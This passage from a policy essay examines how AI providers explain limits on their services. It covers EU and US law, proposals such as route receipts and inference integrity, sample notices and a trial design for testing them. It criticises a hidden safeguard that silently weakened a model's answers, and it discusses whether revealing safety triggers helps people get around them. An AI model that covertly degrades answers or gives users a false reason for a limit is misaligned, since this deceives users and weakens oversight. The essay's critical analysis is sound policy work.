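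Article 17 applies to hosting services, and it is unclear whether ChatGPT is one. *Between Search and Platform* (2026) argues that it is, because it stores what users type and the custom versions they build. The legal scholar Joan Barata told Tech Policy Press, in *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA*, that such a service doesn't seem to fit any of the law's main categories. The difficulty, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *The EU's move*, is that the law assumes other people wrote the content, while a chatbot's provider generates most of it. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that ChatGPT's designation is based on the 159.1 million users of its search function, and consider it an open question whether the chat function will ever be designated separately.

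Even if ChatGPT counts as a hosting service, Article 17 covers only what the user provided. If OpenAI removed someone's custom chatbot for breaking its rules, it would have to give that person a statement of reasons. The same would probably be true if a company suspended an account over forbidden prompts, as Microsoft did to the Copilot user whose familiar prompts stopped working. But when an assistant declines to write something, it leaves the user's own words in place and removes no existing answer. A usage cap is even further from what the article covers, because it isn't a response to illegal or forbidden content.

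### Changing a paid service in the EU

The EU's 2019 directive on digital content and services covers more of what AI subscribers complain about. Article 19 applies when a company changes an ongoing service beyond what is needed to keep it working as agreed. The change is lawful only if the contract allows it and gives a valid reason. The company can't charge extra for the change and must tell the customer clearly what has changed.

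If the change makes the service worse in more than a minor way, the company must also give reasonable advance notice in a form the customer can keep, such as an email. The customer can cancel free of charge within 30 days. The customer does not have this right if the company lets them keep the old version at no extra cost and that version still works as promised.

Suppose a student in Spain pays €200 for a year of an AI chatbot, and after five months the company replaces the default model. If the old model remains in the menu on the same terms, the student can switch back and has no right to cancel under Article 19. If the company has retired it, the right to cancel depends on whether the new model is noticeably worse for the things such a service is normally used for. A student who only misses the old model's tone, as many GPT-4o users did, would have a weak case. A student whose chatbot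 can no longer read long documents would have a much stronger case, and could cancel and get back about €117 for the remaining seven months.

The student learns less from the required reason than it seems, because the reason has to be in the contract, which the company wrote before it knew what it would change. The directive's preamble mentions a new technical environment, a larger number of users and other important operational reasons. A company can list all of these and add legal and security reasons. When it later changes the model, it must describe the change and give its date, but Article 19 doesn't require it to say which reason applied. The courts decide whether saving money is a valid reason.

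Article 19 would still have made some of the earlier silent changes difficult to defend. A company that cuts a subscriber's allowance or lowers the quality of answers without telling anyone has broken the duty to inform, whatever its reason. A bug is different because the company didn't intend to change the service, and the customer can demand a repair instead. The directive protects only consumers, so a developer who uses the chatbot for work isn't covered.

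### Slowed internet traffic and blocked pages

Internet providers, like AI companies, must choose what to limit when too many people use a service at once. The EU's 2015 regulation on open internet access is unusual because it restricts the reasons they may use. Providers may treat kinds of traffic differently for technical reasons but not for commercial ones. They may go further and slow or block particular traffic only to obey the law, protect the network's security or deal with exceptional or temporary congestion, and only for as long as necessary.

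Providers can still sell data caps and slower plans, which are openly commercial limits. Their contracts must explain what these caps and speeds mean in practice and how traffic management could affect the connection. The regulation separates limits that the customer agreed to buy from those needed to manage the network. AT&T's slowdown of its "unlimited" customers would have been hard to fit into either group, because the plans were sold as unlimited and the slowdown continued when the network wasn't busy. In January 2026 the Commission proposed moving these rules into a new Digital Networks Act, but the existing regulation applies until a new law replaces it.

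The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) banned internet providers from blocking or slowing traffic, lifted the ban in 2017 and restored it in 2024, but a federal appeals court struck down the 2024 rules in January 2025. Throughout these changes, providers have had to publish accurate information about how they manage traffic, how well the service performs and what it costs. In its 2017 order, the FCC asked them to disclose the purpose of each congestion practice, what triggers it, any usage limits and how often congestion typically occurs, which is more than any AI company publishes about its usage caps.

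Since 2024, providers have also had to display a standard label with prices, speeds and data allowances. The FCC proposed in October 2025 to drop some of the label's requirements.

Websites can use a reason code to explain a block, though no law requires it. When a browser asks for a page, the server answers with a number, such as 404 for a page it can't find. In December 2015 the group that maintains internet standards approved the code 451, "Unavailable For Legal Reasons", a reference to *Fahrenheit 451*, Ray Bradbury's novel about book burning. The server should also explain who demanded the block, under which law, and which people and pages it affects. It should identify who carried out the block, which may be an internet provider rather than the website.

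Tim Bray, who wrote the standard, acknowledged that an authority may demand secrecy as well as a block, so the absence of a 451 doesn't prove that there was no legal demand. Its presence can mislead too. After the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, some American newspapers showed a 451 page to European readers. The law didn't require anyone to block Europeans. The publishers could have complied with it, but presumably decided that the European audience wasn't worth the expense. The legal reason they gave was true, but it left out the commercial one.

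### The EU AI Act and the planned law on digital fairness

The EU's AI Act requires companies to describe what their systems can't do, but mostly to other companies and to regulators.

| Information | Who must provide it | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities and limitations of a general-purpose model | The model's developer | Businesses that build it into their own products |
| Technical documentation of that model | The model's developer | Authorities, on request |
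| Accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks of a high-risk system | The system's provider | Organizations that use it |
| That a person is dealing with an AI | The system's provider | The person |
| The role a high-risk system played in certain decisions, and their main elements | The organization that used it | The person affected |

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different tasks. High-risk systems include those that help to choose job applicants or assess creditworthiness. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems. Under the rule in the last row, a job applicant may eventually get an explanation if an AI system helped to reject them, but a chatbot user who got a shallow answer won't.

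The limitations in the table are also mainly technical. A developer might have to disclose that its model handles Estonian badly, but not that a cheaper plan uses less reasoning. A business that builds on the model would learn about the problem with Estonian and could decide whether to tell its own customers.

The Commission also plans to propose a Digital Fairness Act in late 2026. Its public consultation in 2025 focused on manipulative design, addictive features, unfair personalization and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. A duty to explain why a service is limited was not among the main topics.

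### Which features make a stated reason informative?

No study has changed one feature of these laws at a time, so their effects have to be inferred from the comparison.

| Rule | Standard for specificity | Fixed list | What the person can do | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US credit notice | Actual factors; "policy" isn't enough | Sample checklist with room for other reasons | Sue | Damages |
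| DSA statement of reasons | "As precise and specific as reasonably possible" | 17 categories in the database | Complain, use an outside dispute body or sue | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
| Article 19 on digital services | A valid reason in the contract | None | Cancel if the service gets noticeably worse | Set by each country |
| HTTP 451 | Names the law and who demanded the block | One code | Nothing under the standard | None |

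Requiring specific reasons seems to matter most, and the requirement works best when the law lists answers that are not acceptable. Both credit law and the DSA require specific reasons, but only the credit rules list unacceptable phrases, so an applicant who receives one knows immediately that the notice is defective. The DSA's standard, "as precise and specific as reasonably possible", leaves much more room for argument.

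A fixed list makes reasons easy to compare and count, but only if its categories match the rules firms apply and don't overlap. The DSA's list describes harms, but many of the platforms' rules aren't about harm. No list covers everything, so a catch-all category is hard to avoid. Regulators could at least require companies to explain in writing each time they use it.

When people can appeal, the firm has a reason to be specific because it may have to defend what it wrote. The details also help people appeal. For example, someone who learns that a lender counted a debt they have already paid can send proof. The right to cancel under Article 19 is cruder, since it lets customers cancel after a bad change without knowing the reason for it.

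Penalties have little effect if nobody enforces them. The DSA allows very large fines, yet statements similar to X's implausible ones from 2023 still appeared in the data for late 2025. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, but over its verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. Penalizing a false reason also requires proof that it is false. An investigator can't get that proof from a well-formed statement alone and would have to compare the statement with the company's internal records of the decision, so the company must keep those records from the start.

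## What should a company say about a limit, and what may it leave out?

A company should tell users when a limit affects them, what kinds of reason there are for it, how long it will last and what they can do about it. It may leave out the exact trigger of a safety check, confidential figures and anything a legal order forbids it to reveal, but it shouldn't give a false reason instead. Hardly any law requires such disclosure for AI products, so for now it depends on what companies are willing to promise.

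### Six candidate rules

The simplest rule is never to weaken an answer without telling the user. According to Fortune (2026), critics of the hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5 thought it undermined the basic expectation that a tool either does the task or lets the user know it won't.

The rule suits limits that depend on the request or the user. When a company weakens only some answers, the baseline is what the same product would have answered if the check hadn't fired. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued in a comment on a draft FTC policy about AI accuracy that there is no "unaltered" baseline, because every AI system reflects subjective design choices at every stage (EFF, 2026). That is right about a model's general habits, such as writing short answers.

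When it announced its draft policy in July 2026, the FTC warned that companies could be deceiving consumers if they distort their systems' outputs for undisclosed ideological objectives. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026) objected to parts of the draft but agreed that people who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know when its makers have designed it for objectives materially different from the ones users reasonably expect. Hidden commercial aims, such as saving money or holding back competitors, could fit that description as well as hidden ideological ones.

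A company should also say whether the reason for a limit is technical, safety-related or commercial. Anthropic accepted something close to this when it reversed the Fable policy. In the statement that Willison reproduced, it told users, "You should have visibility into the safeguards we have in place, and why." A company might give the wrong kind of reason because its staff are guessing or because another kind sounds better. To make this less likely, the part of the product that imposes a limit could record the reason at the time, and the company could base its notice on that record. If nobody knows the cause yet, the company should say so in the notice.

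When the reasons are mixed, a company should name all of them. Taken literally, this would make every notice look the same, because almost any limit has side benefits. Passing a dangerous request to a smaller model also saves a little computing power. The counterfactual test offers a sensible cutoff. A reason belongs in the notice if the company would keep the limit for that reason alone, or would lift the limit if that reason disappeared. The small saving from a safety fallback meets neither condition. (The test still misses some odd cases, such as three weak reasons of which any two would be enough.)

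Users also need to know how long a limit lasts and what they can do about it. EU law requires a platform's statement of reasons to include both where relevant, as Brandes sets out. If a company doesn't know when a limit will end, it can give a condition instead of a time, since breaking a promise would damage users' trust. OpenAI did this in a help article, where it explained that its account-level checks would stop once recent activity no longer looked risky. It also listed what to send to support if a harmless request is repeatedly blocked, including the exact message, the time and the request's ID.

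Dated change notes would cover the limits that affect everyone, such as a lower default effort. Abraham and Bucknall found that eight of the nine providers they examined keep a public changelog, but only two flag changes relevant to safety. Of the seven with a chatbot, none discloses exactly which version of its model the chatbot is running. They propose a log of changes to components such as system prompts, along with two triggers based on the model's behavior. The company would retest the model if a change shifts its abilities or refusals beyond a set threshold, and would update the documentation if the model's answers to a large, fixed set of prompts drift too far.

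Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that companies could game the thresholds by keeping a model's behavior steady on the test prompts while it changes on other prompts. The rule about components avoids this problem because it has no threshold, but it could produce a log too long for anyone to read. A company could keep the full log for developers and auditors and show notices in the product only for the larger changes.

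Finally, a company that has given a wrong explanation should correct it publicly, where people read the original, because users will keep acting on the mistake until they hear otherwise. During the decline of Claude Code, for example, someone who blamed their own settings might have kept adjusting them while the caching bug was still active. The company should publish the correction even though its lawyers may object that it is an admission, and even though it will draw attention to a mistake that few people had noticed. The old wording should stay visible next to the new. Otherwise readers can miss a change in the stated reason, as they could when Anthropic revised Fable's system card.

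### Inference integrity

Some researchers want guarantees about how a company runs its model as well as how it trains the model. The research group Forethought calls this "inference integrity". Inference is the stage at which a trained model answers requests. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that the Fable case exposed a gap, because a mechanism outside the model's normal training worked against the rules Anthropic had published for Claude.

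A company could use similar methods to make an honest model less honest about a sensitive question, or to favor a particular government. The company could target one political party or a single person, and switch the intervention on and off quickly. Governments might also pressure companies to do this, as they have pressured social media companies to hide or promote posts.

Forethought suggests that companies pledge not to use undisclosed interventions that alter or degrade answers under certain conditions. Employees who discovered a breach would then have good grounds to report it. Forethought also wants disclosures to be prominent, because Anthropic had disclosed the Fable safeguard in its system card, but it doesn't say how prominent. To help people judge a particular answer, the pledge would have to require notices where people use the product. It would also need an exception for changes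 the user requests, such as a setting that makes answers shorter.

Its other proposal is a "system spec", which would apply a company's published rules to the whole product. In its March 2026 essay on the Model Spec, OpenAI said the Spec describes "the model, not the entire product", which also includes features such as memory, monitoring and policy enforcement. The Spec did contain some promises about deployment, including one that OpenAI would never use system messages in its own products, such as ChatGPT, to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity. A system spec would extend such promises to classifiers, steering vectors and the software that chooses a model.

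Outsiders can't verify either promise. Forethought concedes that the protection would be rather weak, similar to that of existing model specs, and expects third-party checks to replace it eventually.

### Receipts and neutrality

Such checks could use a record attached to each answer. *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (Schmalbach, 2026) proposes a "route receipt" that lists which model or version answered, whether a fallback or safety restriction applied, and whether the user got the service tier they requested. In April 2026, none of the eight platforms and serving systems in the paper's survey documented a complete receipt, although most exposed parts of one.

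The receipt also records when something did not happen, such as a fallback or a safety intervention. This would have helped the researchers who worried that Fable was sabotaging their work, if they believed the entry. The receipt is less useful for identifying motives. In a worked example, the reason given for a downgrade is "capacity", which could also cover a decision to reserve chips for customers who pay more.

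Companies such as OpenAI sell access to their models to businesses whose products compete with their own chatbots. *AI Neutrality* (2026), a policy report from Vanderbilt University, recommends going beyond disclosure and requiring these companies to treat such customers neutrally. For a business that can't easily switch to another model, that could be more useful than an honest notice that its supplier is restricting it as a competitor. But a regulator enforcing neutrality would have to distinguish safety restrictions from competitive ones, so companies would still have to document their reasons.

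### When is it reasonable to withhold a reason?

Details about a safeguard can help people get around it, which is why Anthropic first chose a hidden one for Fable. Two commenters on *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* disagreed about how much secrecy helps, and neither offered evidence. One argued that China would need only a few hours to learn the pattern of the weakened answers, so secrecy would mainly fool ordinary people. The other doubted this, because someone who has never seen the unrestricted answers has nothing to compare the weakened ones with.

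Both addressed whether to reveal that a limit applied at all. Once a company shows a notice, the word "safety" tells little more to someone who already knows what they asked for. Naming the sentence, file or score that triggered the check would tell them much more, so there is a good case for keeping that detail private.

A second worry is that people stop reading notices if they see too many. Schmalbach argues that too many labels distract even experienced users and can make a product feel "anxious, bureaucratic, or broken". This is plausible, though Schmalbach has no experiment to support it. To avoid the problem, a company could show only the facts that change the answer and keep the rest in a record that users can open. It could also remove needless limits, such as a check that flags "What is protein?", because they give people good reason to ignore notices.

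Customers may also punish a company for admitting a commercial motive. Suppose two companies cut their allowances in the same week because of costs, and one admits it while the other blames high demand. Some customers may leave the first company for the second, even though both had the same motive. This risk is a reason for a rule that binds all companies, but a poor reason for silence, because the customers who leave are acting on information that matters to them. A company can reasonably keep its exact costs and supplier contracts confidential, although this makes its explanation harder to check.

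Some legal orders forbid a company from revealing that they exist. A company limiting its product because of such an order can't give the true reason, but it can avoid inventing another one. It could say "We can't give the reason for this limit", but if it used that notice only for secret orders, the notice would reveal the order. It would have to use the same notice for other confidential reasons too, and explain in its general policies that the law sometimes prevents it from giving a reason.

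### Naming the kind but not the trigger

In most cases, the best compromise is to tell users that a limit applied and what kind of reason was behind it, without revealing exactly what triggered it. OpenAI's help article did roughly this. It listed two general causes for the extra checks, the content of the current request and a high volume of recent requests that looked risky, but gave no thresholds.

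This compromise also withholds useful details from honest users. The developer with an old attack log in the project folder would learn that a cybersecurity check had fired, but not that the log had triggered it. To help these users, the company could let support staff look up the request by its ID and give verified security professionals more detail.

A broad label such as "safety" can also hide a second reason. Schmalbach proposes marking each omission in the receipt, explaining why the information is missing, and giving auditors a fuller version. An auditor could then compare what users saw with the company's internal record of the decision. Without such a check, users would see the same notice whether the company had withheld a trigger for a good reason or hidden a commercial motive.

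### Four sample notices

These notices are for an imaginary assistant with two models, Large and Small. The first concerns a fault.

> A fault on our side has made some of Large's answers worse since about 9:40 this morning, possibly including answers in this conversation. We don't know the cause yet. Please check anything Large has written since then. We'll post a message here when we've fixed it.

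The phrase "on our side" saves people from rewriting their prompts to solve a problem they didn't cause. They can use the starting time to decide which work to check. The notice includes "possibly" because a company often knows that a fault is affecting the service before it knows which answers are wrong. The notice doesn't estimate a repair time because any estimate would be a guess while the cause is unknown.

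The next is for a safety fallback.

> Our cybersecurity safety check flagged this request, so Small answered instead of Large. The check sometimes flags legitimate work, and this doesn't mean you broke a rule. You can choose Large again for your next message, report a mistake or apply for verified access.

"Flagged" is more accurate than "violated" because an automated check found a resemblance and nobody has judged the user. The notice names both models so the user knows to check the answer more carefully. It names the topic but not the words that triggered the check. If the flagged text stays in the conversation and could trigger the check again, the company should say so. Otherwise, people will switch back to Large and not know why it fails again.

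A usage cap needs numbers.

> You've used all 2 million tokens in your five-hour allowance for Large. It resets at 6:20 p.m. We cap usage because we're short of computing capacity at busy times and because unlimited use would cost us more than your plan brings in. You can use Small now at no extra charge, wait for the reset or buy more usage.

The notice states the size of the allowance, which companies usually omit, so that users can tell if the company later reduces it. Citing only "high demand" would be misleading when the same notice offers more usage for money, so the company also gives the commercial reason. It lists the free options before the paid one because the explanation could otherwise look like a sales pitch.

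The last notice is for a restriction with both safety and competitive reasons.

> We restrict help with building advanced AI models, so Small answered this request instead of Large. We don't want to speed up developers who may lack adequate safeguards, and we don't want people to use our product to build competing ones. We would keep the restriction for either reason alone. It has no planned end date. If your request was about something else, you can report the mistake.

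Both reasons appear in one sentence and in equally plain words, so the commercial one isn't an afterthought. "Competing" is clearer than "in line with our terms", which identifies the rule but not its purpose. Saying that either reason alone would be enough to keep the restriction lets people predict what would happen if the other no longer applied. A company should say this only if it is true, and otherwise should state which reason is decisive. "Restrict" is better than "can't help with" because the model can do the work.

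### Scoring what users believe

A company could test these notices by asking people, each time they reach a limit, how likely they think it is that the reason was technical, safety or commercial. If each limit has a single reason, the three probabilities should add up to 1. The Brier score is the sum of the squared errors for all three, and ranges from 0 (certain and right) to 2 (certain and wrong).

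| Technical | Safety | Commercial | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.81 | 1.34 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.11 + 0.11 + 0.44 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04 | 0.06 |

The person in the top row is worse off than someone who knows nothing and divides the probability equally. A notice that moves people from the middle row to the bottom row makes their beliefs more accurate, even if they like the company less afterwards.

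People get the lowest (best) expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who thinks there is a 70% chance of a commercial reason and a 30% chance of a technical one can expect a score of 0.42 by reporting those numbers. If they claim to be certain that the reason is commercial, their expected score rises to 0.60, because they have a 30% chance of scoring 2.

This version of the score assumes that only one answer is true, so it needs a small change when a limit has more than one reason. Researchers can ask three separate questions, such as "How likely is it that safety was part of the reason?", and add the squared errors. Suppose a limit has both safety and commercial reasons but the notice mentions only safety. A trusting reader might answer 5% for technical, 95% for safety and 10% for commercial, which scores 0.82. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.75. So a true but incomplete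 reason can leave someone with less accurate beliefs than no information would. If the notice gives both reasons and the reader raises the commercial figure to 90%, the score drops to 0.02.

### A randomized trial of notices

To calculate these scores, researchers need to know the true reasons. They could run a small AI service of their own, with a real budget and two paid plans, and record why they set each limit. They would randomly assign users to one of four groups:

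1. No notice.
2. A notice that a limit applied.
3. A notice that also names the kinds of reason.
4. A notice that adds how long the limit lasts and what the user can do.

The trial should last at least a few weeks. Nahar and colleagues point out that people usually see a series of responses and update their impression of a system as they go. Some participants in each group should therefore run into limits often and others rarely.

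The size of the trial depends on how much people's average scores vary. If the standard deviation is 0.5, detecting a difference of 0.1 between two groups takes about 400 people in each, or 1,600 in all. This assumes the usual 5% risk of a false positive and 80% chance of finding a real difference.

Some of the notices must be incomplete. If every notice named all the reasons, participants could get excellent scores by believing whatever they read. Suppose one reader always gives an unmentioned commercial reason a 5% chance. A second reader does the same, but raises the estimate to 70% when paying lifts the limit and the notice gives no commercial reason. If all notices are complete, both readers average 0.0025, where lower is better. If a fifth of the notices leave out a commercial reason, and paying lifts the limit in just those cases, the first reader averages 0.18 and the second 0.02.

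Testing incomplete notices would also show whether detailed explanations mislead people more when something is missing. Suppose a detailed notice improves the score by 0.10 when it is complete and worsens it by 0.40 when it isn't. Detailed notices would then help on average only if fewer than one in five were incomplete. A company that often leaves out its commercial reasons could therefore make its users' beliefs less accurate by explaining its limits in more detail.

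Researchers should also record what people do next, such as waiting, rewording, paying or leaving, and whether that was a good choice given the true reason for the limit. They should measure satisfaction separately. To test whether disclosure makes safety checks easier to get past, they could pay testers to try to get past a harmless stand-in for one under each kind of notice.

An AI company could run a similar trial on its own product without any new deception by comparing any current notices that are incomplete with complete versions. Before the trial starts, it should publish its plan and give an outside researcher its records of the true reasons, so that it can't revise them after seeing the results.
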